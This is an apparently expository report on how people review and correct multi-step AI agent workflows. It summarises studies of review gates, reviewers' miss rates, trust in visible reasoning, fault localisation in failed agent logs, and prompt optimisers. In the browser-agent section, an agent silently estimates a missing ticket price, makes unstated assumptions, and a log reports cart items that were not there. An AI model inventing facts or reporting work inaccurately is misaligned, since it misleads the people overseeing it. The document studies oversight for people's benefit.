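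A reviewer also doesn't have to read every final answer. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of finished cases a person must review for the whole system to reach a chosen level of reliability. It tests 16 AI systems on 750 medical audit cases, such as determining whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but to qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%.

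That is a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases between two systems with almost the same accuracy. The number of reviews depends on whether the wrong answers can be picked out. If a system's wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones, the reviewer has to read many good answers to find the bad ones.

The review rates are high for such a small improvement. A perfect reviewer who chose cases at random would need to read only about 12% of them to raise average accuracy from 72.8% to 76%. The READY procedure requires statistical evidence from held-out cases, which may partly explain its higher rates. Its measurements cover finished cases, so they don't show whether reviewing the evidence partway through an audit would take less of a clinician's time.

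More approval requests can also make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows this with a simulated reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate.

In the library's five-step workflow, the obvious place for a gate is after step 2, which turns each letter into a row of a table. Every later step depends on that table, and the reviewer can still compare each row with its letter. Once step 3 groups the reasons, a mislabelled letter is hard to find. But reading all 60 rows at a minute each would take an hour, which is a lot of work for a one-page summary.

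The reviewer could instead read every row from a translated letter and every row where the writer's position is unclear. It would be sensible to add ten of the remaining rows, chosen at random, because the model may record a definite but wrong position even for a letter in plain English. If any of those ten contains a mistake, the reviewer should read the rest of the table before the next step uses it. Someone can then check the finished page more briefly by comparing its claims with the table and the program's count of objections.

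## Reading intermediate outputs: why reviewers miss errors

The reviewer at the library's review gate sees a letter and the model's row side by side. The row gives the writer's position as "objects" and the reason as "the evening bus", with a supporting sentence from the letter. To judge the row, the reviewer has to know what a correct one would look like, including the exact words the designer allows for a position. The reviewer also has to read the whole letter, because the model chose the quotation. If the writer would accept the earlier closing in return for Sunday opening and the model left that out, nothing in the row would show the omission. The reviewer then has to accept the row, correct it or send it back.

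A reviewer can go wrong at any of these points and still feel the review went well. The row at least has a short source beside it, whereas an agent's trace may draw on dozens of web pages. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that anyone who approves an agent's actions must track its goal, plan, current state and past actions, while judging each action as an expert would. They present a position rather than an experiment, but the amount of reading is a real obstacle. When Wang and colleagues collected failed runs, they dropped seven traces of more than 200,000 characters because nobody could read them in one pass. A trace of that length has over 30,000 words and would take about two hours to read.

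### Checking for the wrong thing

Software is a good place to study reviewing because researchers can plant an error and see who finds it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each build six short Python functions with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the required automatic checks but contained a "silent" defect. In two others, the code was wrong and failed the checks, and in the rest it was correct. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

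In one task, the function had to add up a member's charges, and its silent defect was ignoring refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

The study produced 71 usable results for silent defects:

| How the review ended | Tasks |
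|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Nearly all participants did some extra checking, so laziness doesn't explain much. The largest group of failures came from general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. Participants usually failed to produce the evidence that would have revealed the error, because they hadn't thought of what might be wrong. They seldom misread evidence they had. One participant who did think of a possible fault noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the function ignored capital letters, tested that, and found the error.

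A reviewer at a gate could therefore use a list of the mistakes the step is known to make. The designer will already have most of this list from testing the prompt.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived. After three tasks, the researchers showed them their results. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks then barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, but the success rate rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did extra checking about as often as before, but more of it concerned the task's requirements. Some of the rise in success may have come from practice, and some from suspicion, since one participant said the results made them think there might be a trap.

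Participants took 10.8 minutes on average for tasks in which they recognised the defect, compared with 5.8 when they missed it. Anyone who finds a defect then has to spend time fixing it, so this difference does not show that slower reviewers catch more errors.

A visible failure seemed to sharpen people's attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, it is a problem for anyone reviewing a reliable step, where most errors follow a long run of good outputs.

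Success rates ranged from 8% for one planted defect to 75% for another, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, so the overall rate of 39% shouldn't be taken as typical of reviewers. Participants who had used agents more did no better, so subject knowledge seems to matter more here than experience with the tool.

### Doing the steps instead of reading them

One possible remedy is to have people work through the steps themselves before they see the AI's answers. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* with 233 people recruited online, who read Wikipedia passages to judge whether ten claims were true. Each claim had three parts. For example, one claim stated that Warren described the moth *Teldenia strigosa* in 1903, that it lives in New Guinea and on Goodenough Island, and that its forewings are 12.5 to 15 mm long.

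The AI system split each claim into its parts, checked them and combined the results into a verdict. It used GPT-3.5 and a smaller open model, and was right about seven of the ten claims. Participants made an initial judgement, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their mind. The four groups differed in what else they saw or did. The last two columns of this table show averages of the published accuracy for each claim.

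| What people saw or did | All ten claims | AI right (seven claims) | AI wrong (three claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the AI's verdict | 71% | 86% | 34% |
| Also saw the AI's steps and its answer to each | 67% | 86% | 24% |
| Worked through the steps first, then saw the AI's | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| Did the same and rated each passage as evidence | 62% | 74% | 32% |

Someone who copied the AI would have scored 70%. Only the group that never saw the steps beat that score, by a small margin.

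He and colleagues conclude that working through the steps can help when the AI's advice is misleading. People who did so accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who only read its steps. But they did no better on the three wrong verdicts than people who saw only the verdict, and they did about 7 points worse when the AI was right.

The averages also combine different results for true and false claims. Across all ten claims, people who worked through the steps did slightly better than the verdict-only group on the false ones (69% against 66%) and much worse on the true ones (63% against 75%). Working through the steps raised accuracy from 9% to 26% on the moth claim and from 59% to 63% on another false claim, both of which the AI had called true. It lowered accuracy from 33% to 15% on the one true claim that the AI called false.

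People who checked a claim in parts may simply have been readier to answer "false". A claim is true only if all its parts are, so checking three parts gives people three chances to find a reason for doubt. One true claim had a part that the supplied passages couldn't settle, and accuracy on it fell from 80% to 50%. The study included only three wrong verdicts, so it is hard to tell general doubt from a real ability to spot the AI's mistakes.

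Showing people the AI's steps thus increased overreliance, and making them do the steps themselves replaced some of it with underreliance. If the accuracy rates in the table stayed the same, people who worked through the steps would be more accurate overall than people who read the AI's steps only if the AI was right less than about 62% of the time. They would be more accurate than people who saw just the verdict only if the AI was almost always wrong.

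Asking people to rate the evidence was meant to make them more careful. They found this more mentally demanding than any other version, and more frustrating than seeing only the verdict. Yet they judged the separate parts no more accurately, and their ratings matched an expert's 64% of the time. The researchers suspect that the extra load cancelled out any benefit. That seems plausible, though the study didn't test it separately.

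To support their case for working through the steps, the researchers split the people who had done so into two halves by how accurately they judged the parts. The more accurate half got 70% of the claims right, and the other half got 58%. The paper describes this as high and low "consideration" of the steps, but the researchers made the split afterwards, and people who are good at checking facts would do well on both the parts and the whole. The more accurate half's advantage came from accepting good advice, and they were no better at keeping a correct answer when the AI advised against it. Even this half only matched the whole group that saw only verdicts.

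Gates could still help in a workflow. The parts of the claims in this study were largely independent, and the AI did not use participants' corrections, whereas the library's later steps would use a corrected row. But the study suggests that making reviewers redo a step won't by itself improve their judgement of the final answer.

### A sensible process with a wrong answer

Studies of an agent that operates a web browser suggest how reading the steps can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, the shared-plan interface, which also displays a description of each action and a series of screenshots.

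Participants ran several tasks at once and could step in at any time. Together, person and agent got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 lists of tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 comparisons between annual passes and day tickets for an aquarium. These counts exclude runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but there were only two.

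In six runs, the agent couldn't find the aquarium's price for a child's ticket and estimated one instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right total. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed that.

The next study gave participants finished answers to judge, along with different summaries of what the agent had done. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said it was because the process looked reasonable. One participant believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical."

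Reviewers can miss errors because the same plan can produce a right answer or a wrong one. In the aquarium example, a sensible plan is to find the price of a pass, find the ticket prices, multiply those by four visits and subtract. An agent that makes up the child's price follows this plan just as closely as one that finds it on the website.

Suppose a process looks sensible in 90% of runs that end in a right answer and 80% of runs that end in a wrong one. If half of all answers are right, seeing a sensible process should raise a reviewer's confidence only from 50% to 53%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a sensible process can feel like strong evidence of a right answer when it is weak evidence.

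Reading the process is still a good way to find a missing step. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never read the reviews to see whether the reviewer had a child. But according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, even experienced programmers can rely too much on the plan by treating it as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

### Whether visible reasoning raises trust

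A model's written reasoning may also persuade readers, whether or not it reflects the model's computation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam to high-school graduates. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem, like a reviewer at the library who has to judge a translation without knowing Polish.

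Each of five groups had 25 people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. The reasoning came from DeepSeek R1, a model that makes its full reasoning text available.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted a right answer | Accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
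| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper's abstract claims that reasoning and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers, whether or not they were correct. The table supports this for one-sided arguments, although acceptance of wrong answers rose only slightly. It doesn't support it for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. On these figures, the reasoning helped people somewhat, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which is a poor result for anyone relying on them as reviewers.

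People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the improvement over showing no explanation was about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance.

When people said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Explanations that feel helpful may make people too ready to accept answers. But people rated the explanation after judging the answer, so having accepted an answer may also have led them to rate its explanation as more helpful.

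Other experiments are less reassuring about explanations in general. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) says earlier research often found that explanations make an AI seem more reliable even when the explanations are wrong. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they were given sources or when the explanation contained statements that couldn't all be true.

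Sources and inconsistencies give readers something to check or compare, while a smooth explanation mostly leads them to agree. Comparing the library's page with the program's count of objections helps in the same way, because a reviewer can see that two numbers differ without knowing how the model works.

### Pointing out requirements and assumptions

If reviewers miss errors because they don't know what to check, a display could show them what to look for. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried this in one of the three summaries from their study of finished answers. It had a checklist of what the task required, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying a museum membership doesn't want guest passes. The other two were a flowchart of the agent's actions and a short text with links to screenshots.

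Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 65% of the time with the list of requirements and assumptions, 52% with the linked text and 39% with the flowchart. But each summary came with its own set of tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. The list also took the longest to use, nearly nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for each of the others. One participant complained that it tore the context apart, and people using it went back to the full trace more often.

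The final study gave 12 new participants an improved version in which each requirement and assumption linked to the relevant part of the trace. Participants judged four answers with this version and four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI display. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the results and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

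| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Seconds taken when the person caught an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, out of 7, when the person missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide, and those for accuracy and speed are consistent with no effect. The unwelcome effect on confidence is the clearest of the three.

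The small gain in accuracy came entirely from judgements of right answers. Participants made 48 judgements with each display, 24 of them on wrong answers, and the published figures imply that they caught 13 of those 24 with each display. They rejected two right answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one. So the new display may have slightly reduced underreliance, but it did not reduce overreliance.

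The researchers suggest that the checklist's green ticks may have made reviewers too confident. They wrote the checklist by hand but deliberately based it on the agent's own account, so a requirement wrongly marked complete in the trace still got a tick. Reviewers saw the same mistake in both places and may have taken one as confirming the other. They also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss an error elsewhere.

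Showing assumptions seems safer than showing ticks because it reveals a choice without marking it as correct. A reviewer who reads "Estimated the child's ticket at $20" may check the aquarium's website, but one who sees a tick beside "Found all ticket prices" may assume there is no need. The study didn't compare the two separately, so this is a guess. In a real system, a model would also have to write the list of assumptions, and it could easily leave out the one that matters most. Two participants rightly became suspicious when the list had few or no entries. Longer lists would help with that, but reviewers would again have to do the reading that the display was supposed to save them.

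Other new displays have had similarly mixed results. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' traces in 90 seconds on average, compared with 145 seconds using an existing display. They only had to find information, such as what the agent had produced, so the test doesn't show that they would be better at judging whether it was right. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a display that breaks a model's answers about research papers into claims and links each one to evidence. Its 26 participants reported less trust in the model, but the change in how much they relied on it was not statistically significant. Some had little time to edit the answers, which may have hidden a difference.

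### Finding out what a reviewer misses

The earlier calculations for a ten-step workflow assumed that a reviewer misses 30% of faulty outputs. People in the last browser study missed 11 of 24, or 46%, even with software that displayed the trace and time to look things up. At that rate, the workflow with a step reliability of 0.8 and a check at every step gives a correct final answer 34% of the time, instead of 49%. The errors in these studies may have been harder to find than most, so a designer shouldn't simply adopt the 46% figure, but asking reviewers how confident they feel won't give a better estimate.

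The library could plant some errors, as the coding researchers did. The designer changes a position in one row, removes a condition from another, and sees which errors the reviewer catches. Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate of the reviewer's catch rate, since a reviewer who catches seven could plausibly have a true rate from about 35% to 93%. But they can still show which kinds of error the reviewer misses. If the reviewer catches every wrong position but none of the missing conditions, the designer can replace the question "Is this row correct?" with "Does the writer say what would change their mind?"

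That question takes longer to answer because the reviewer has to read each letter to the end. The designer also has to remember to remove the planted errors before the table goes on to step 3.

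## Stepping in: finding and correcting the step that went wrong

The library's notice is ready to go on the door when a clerk who opened the post sees that it doesn't mention the evening bus, which several people had written to complain about. One of the five steps left it out. The staff have to find out which one, then correct it without damaging the correct output of the other steps.

The faulty step is the first one that turned a correct input into a wrong output. With a saved trace, the clerk can start in the middle by checking the grouped reasons from step 3. If the bus is there, step 4 or step 5 dropped it. If it isn't, the clerk checks the table from step 2. Each check roughly halves the number of steps that could be at fault, so finding the faulty one takes at most three checks for five steps, four for ten and seven for a hundred.

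This works when there is only one error, it stays visible in later steps, and the person can tell whether each output is right. A missing bus meets these conditions, but a wrong answer from an agent that has visited thirty web pages may not. Any of the pages could have misled the agent, and some of its mistakes may not have affected the answer.

### What it takes a person to find the error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, compiled Who&When, a collection of 184 logs in which a team of agents failed to answer a question. A program had assembled the teams in 126 of the logs, and the other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents.

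The researchers call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and carrying on correctly from there, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours applying this definition to the logs, or about 27 minutes of expert time per failure. They spent some of that time opening the websites an agent had visited, to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

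The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed the doubtful ones until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. The final labels are therefore a consensus, and two people working alone would probably agree less often.

People can also disagree because they are looking for different things. In their study of failed agents, Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure. A language model marked this fault in 88 of the Who&When logs. It was the experts' decisive step in 40 logs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. When it was earlier, the plan or the agent's list of facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the agent acted on it at the decisive step. A reviewer who corrected only that step would leave the assumption in place for the agent to use again. Nobody measured how well the model's markings agreed with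 people's, so the 37 cases can't be counted as mistakes by the experts.

In 34 of their 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues also recorded a second, independent fault that carried through to the failure, so it is worth looking for other errors after finding one.

The fault may not lie with any agent. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One logs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The experts blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25. Their labels may still be fair if the run was already beyond recovery when the filter stopped the coordinator, but a reviewer who reads only what the agents wrote could spend a long time improving the wrong thing. This finding is firmer than the study's others because it comes from a text search of the logs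 and doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

### Asking a model to find it

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then tried to save people this work by giving a language model the log of a failed run. The model either read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that it judged to contain the mistake.

The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. On the Magentic-One logs, the best accuracy for naming the step was only 8.77%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Even OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, among the strongest reasoning models of the time, were not accurate enough to be useful. These results are from 2025, and current models may do considerably better.

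Some of this difficulty would remain with a better model, because small errors of judgement add up over a long log. Finding the faulty step in a 32-step log by repeated halving takes five decisions. If the model makes each one correctly 80% of the time, it reaches the right step only 33% of the time. Reading one step at a time risks false alarms instead. If the model wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps and the real mistake is at step 20, it has a 38% chance of reaching that step without a false alarm. Both error rates are invented, but neither is unusually high.

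Locating a fault is easier when there is a healthy run to compare with. Yu and colleagues, who measured how planted errors travel between agents, also deliberately disabled one agent's function and tried to identify that agent. Because an agent can do badly just from receiving bad input, their method subtracts the deterioration that the earlier agents would explain and picks the agent with the most left over. It found the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose work had deteriorated most.

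They then let each method restore the original prompt of one agent. With their method, accuracy rose from about 17% to 31%, nearly the 32% of the undamaged system. The researchers call the search for the fault exploratory, and the system was weak even before they damaged it. They had also created the faults themselves, so the remedy was known. The method is more helpful for a workflow that has stopped working, such as after a change of model, than for one that has never produced a right answer.

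### Naming the kind of failure

A reviewer who can't find the exact step that went wrong may still recognise the kind of failure. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) presented MAST, a widely used list of failure types, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they based it on 150 traces that expert annotators had examined. The annotators' agreement was 0.88 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the full collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, labelled by a language model.

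MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

| Group | Examples | Where a designer might look |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent disobeys the task description, repeats a step or loses the conversation history | The prompts and the rules for stopping |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or fails to ask when something is unclear | The hand-offs |
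| Task verification | An agent stops too early or approves a wrong output | The checks |

The list of failures in MAST reflects the systems it was drawn from, in which the agents shared a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their information private. These agents have no shared history to lose, and some of the failures that do occur among them have no counterpart in MAST.

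Cemri and colleagues expect some of these failures to remain even with better models. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they compare agents to capable people who can still fail together in a badly organised company. The comparison is reasonable for hand-offs, since a step can't use a letter it never receives. It is less convincing for disobeying instructions, which a better model may do less often.

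*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied MAST to its own agents, found that verification failures strongly predicted failure of the whole task. But a designer can't tell from that label what to repair. Of the 44 failed runs that Wang and colleagues labelled "incorrect verification", 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with an invented fact, 6 with a corrupted hand-off, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective task description. A verifier that looks up sources might have caught the invented facts, but it would have approved a well-sourced answer to the wrong question.

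Models may also disagree about the cause of an error. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three model judges the same final responses and correct answers, and the judges disagreed about the details of what had gone wrong. They did not have the traces, so their diagnoses were partly guesses. A reviewer who wants a useful diagnosis from a model should at least supply the trace.

### Running it again or changing it

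The easiest correction is to rerun the workflow from just before the fault. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have restarted with the same fault. Similarly, agents that noticed a problem often changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, and the problem returned in another form.

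In those 56 runs, someone would have had to change the plan or the instructions. *Plan-Then-Execute* tested how well people do this. Its 248 participants worked with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some could edit the plan before the agent started, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The agent's plan was faulty for three tasks and correct for the other three. The table shows how often the task ended correctly.

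| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Faulty | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Faulty | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Faulty | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
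| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars. The plan put both transactions in one main step, which the agent turned into a single action, so it bought the euros and stopped. The fix was to split the step in two. Editing raised the plan's average quality from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4 on a five-point scale, and about one person in eight or ten completed both transactions. People who could intervene only during execution never succeeded, because by then they couldn't add an action.

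Editing did not help with the other two faulty plans. The television plan ended with a step to "notify the user". The agent had no suitable action for this step, and in the paper's example it submitted the repair request again. People should have deleted the step, but average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.0 to 2.7 for those who only planned and to 2.9 for those who did both.

With the alarms, there was nothing to repair. The agent was right 95% of the time alone, but only 75% of the time when people edited its plan. Letting people correct the execution as well recovered some of the lost accuracy.

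The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who watched the execution could catch this, and the share who ended up with the right trip rose from 6% to 23%. More generally, about a third of the runs with a top-rated plan went wrong during execution.

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is very old, so its error rates mean little today. The currency fault also depended on an artificial rule about the format of plans. People may be better at spotting a missing flight than at spotting a step that contains two actions. The damage to correct plans is harder to dismiss, although the same unfamiliar format may have contributed to it.

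People who took part in a stage were less confident about it, but their trust was no more accurate. Trust counted as accurate when someone trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a faulty one, and all four groups did this about half the time. For the results of execution, trust was accurate about 65% of the time in every group. At least 90% of those who couldn't edit the television plan trusted it. Editing plans made the work more mentally demanding, more hurried and more frustrating, and correcting actions took more effort.

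One difficulty was that people couldn't see what an edit would do, because they changed a sentence in the plan and the agent turned it into an action only later. The researchers suggest showing the expected action beside each step and letting the agent do a trial run in simulation so that people can see the result before deciding whether to change anything.

### Editable steps in data analysis

People also feel more in control when they can change each step, but that doesn't necessarily mean they get more right answers. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, gave 18 experienced analysts three tools based on GPT-4 Turbo. The first worked like an ordinary chat and solved the whole task at once. The second divided the work into editable assumptions, an editable plan and editable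 code. The third worked through the task in small steps, each with its own editable assumptions and code.

Each person did two tasks with each tool, for a total of 108 attempts. One task was to find the five highest-rated Nivea products. To get it right, they had to notice that the data listed several Nivea sub-brands separately and that the ratings needed cleaning before the program could compare them.

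Participants felt significantly more in control with the two editable tools, and found it easier to check the work and fix it. But in 31 attempts, they said they had finished while errors remained, although the researchers had told them that finding the AI's mistakes was their job. A researcher then gave them a hint, which happened 13 times with the chat, 10 times with the tool that had three editable parts and 8 times with the one that used small steps. The differences in hints and in average time (about 9, 11 and 10 minutes, respectively) could easily be due to chance. Seven attempts never succeeded, four of them with the small steps.

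With 36 attempts per tool, the study could have missed a modest benefit. One participant commented that going step by step led to "more reflecting from my side", while another felt less need to validate the result after inspecting every step. Inspecting each step can reassure people enough that they don't check the result as a whole.

The tasks were also unusually favourable to intervention. The researchers had chosen and altered them so that the AI failed in all ten test runs with each tool. There was always an error to repair and no risk of spoiling a correct answer, as intervention did in the alarm task in *Plan-Then-Execute*.

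### Why an early edit creates later work

Several of Kazemitabaar and colleagues' participants avoided correcting early steps because changing an early assumption made the tool regenerate everything below it and discard any edits they had made there. One participant discovered this only when an earlier correction had vanished. Another worried about having to "read everything every time" after a small change. The tool saved the old version in a separate tab, but the later steps in that version still rested on the old assumption.

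The later outputs need to be regenerated because they came from an input that the user has declared wrong. If someone corrects step *k* of an *n*-step workflow after the whole run, *n* − *k* outputs need to be replaced and reread. In the ten-step workflow with six-minute checks, correcting step 2 means 48 minutes of rereading, while correcting step 9 means 6 minutes.

The new outputs can also contain new errors. If each step is 95% reliable, all eight steps after a corrected step 2 will be right only 66% of the time. The reviewer can't rely on earlier approvals of these steps, because their outputs have changed.

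A reviewer with several corrections to make should therefore start with the earliest. Suppose steps 2 and 7 of a ten-step workflow both need correcting. A reviewer who corrects step 7 first has to read three new outputs, then another eight after correcting step 2, which also undoes the correction to step 7. A reviewer who starts with step 2 can correct step 7 before the later steps run again, and reads only eight outputs in total. Correcting an output at a gate is better still, because the later steps haven't run yet.

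The tool can reduce the rereading by highlighting the later parts that an edit has made invalid, which one participant preferred to regenerating everything. At the library, correcting one writer's position changes one row, the count and perhaps a sentence on the page, so the other 59 rows can stay as they are. A designer can also store a correction as an instruction, such as "mention the evening bus if any letter does", so that it applies whenever the step runs. A sentence typed into the draft is lost when the draft is regenerated.

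The reviewer could leave the early steps alone and add the bus to the notice by hand, which may be sensible for a notice that will hang on the door for a month. But the table would still lack the bus, so the trace would no longer explain the notice, and the next document the staff make from the table would also omit the bus.

### When a correction is likely to help

Both user studies can be described with three probabilities. Let *w* be the chance that a step's output is wrong, *r* the chance that a person who steps in repairs a wrong output, and *s* the chance that the person spoils a correct one. Without the person, the output is right with probability 1 − *w*. With the person, it is right with probability:

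(1 − *w*)(1 − *s*) + *wr*

The difference is *wr* − (1 − *w*)*s*, the repairs minus the damage. Stepping in therefore improves accuracy only if:

*w* > *s* ÷ (*r* + *s*)

If people repair 70% of wrong outputs and spoil 5% of correct ones, they do more good than harm when the step is wrong more than 6.7% of the time. If the step is wrong only 5% of the time, they do slightly more harm than good. A more reliable step produces more correct outputs that a reviewer could spoil, so its reviewer needs to be very reluctant to change anything. In the data analysis study, every output was wrong by design (*w* = 1), so any repair was a gain.

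Group averages from *Plan-Then-Execute* give rough estimates of how often people repair failures and spoil successes. Editing the plan turned 10% of failures into successes on the currency task and about 21% of successes into failures on the alarm task. At these rates, editing would help only if plans were wrong more than 68% of the time. People who took part only in execution repaired about 18% of failures on the Japan trip task and spoiled about 6% of successes on the alarm task, so their involvement would help if the agent's actions were wrong more than 26% of the time.

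These thresholds combine tasks that showed large effects, and they depend heavily on which tasks are included. If the currency task replaced the trip task, the repair rate for execution would be zero. The averages also obscure cases where one person's repair cancelled out another's damage. They still fit the researchers' conclusion that taking part in execution helped more consistently than editing plans.

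The calculation changes once someone knows that the final answer is wrong, because changing a sound step by mistake in a failed run mostly wastes time. Changing a prompt is riskier because it affects every later run, including those that would have gone well. After changing a prompt, the designer can rerun the saved test cases to estimate *r* from the share of old failures that now pass and *s* from the share of old successes that now fail.

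Finally, stepping in takes time. If a wrong output costs *V* minutes of trouble later and an intervention takes *c* minutes, including any rereading, it is worthwhile when:

*V* × (*wr* − (1 − *w*)*s*) > *c*

Suppose the library's reviewer takes a minute per row, corrects 70% of the wrong rows and introduces errors into 1% of the correct ones. If 5% of the rows from letters in English are wrong, reading them all saves time only if a wrong row would cause more than about 39 minutes of extra work later. If 30% of the rows from translated letters are wrong, that threshold falls to about 5 minutes.

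## Handing design and checking to models

Writing the library's five prompts, retesting them after every edit and spending a minute reading each row is a lot of work for one page about opening hours. Models can take over parts of this work. Programs can rewrite the prompts, search for better steps and check what one step passes to the next, but people still have to supply something in each case, and sometimes they also take on a new task.

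### Letting a program rewrite the prompts

A prompt optimiser automates the trial and error of prompt writing. It runs a prompt on examples, scores the results, changes the prompt and runs it again.

DSPy, a programming framework from 2023, was an early way to automate prompt design for workflows with several steps. The designer declares what each step receives and returns, then supplies example inputs and a metric for scoring the final answer. In its simplest form, DSPy runs the workflow on these inputs, keeps the runs that score well, and copies each step's inputs and outputs from those runs into that step's prompt as examples for the model to imitate. Nobody has to write ideal outputs for the intermediate steps. But a run can include a wrong step and still reach the right answer, in which case DSPy copies the wrong step into the prompt as an example.

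Newer optimisers rewrite the instructions themselves. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one in which a model reads traces to work out what to change. The designer supplies the steps with rough prompts, a set of training examples, a metric and a limit on the number of runs. The designer also supplies a feedback function, which returns comments along with the score, such as the error message from a program that failed. GEPA then repeats this cycle:

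1. It picks one version of the workflow and one step within it.
2. It runs that version on a few training examples and collects the traces, scores and comments.
3. A language model reads these with the step's current prompt and writes a new prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same examples. If the average score rises, it keeps the version and scores it on a second set of examples.

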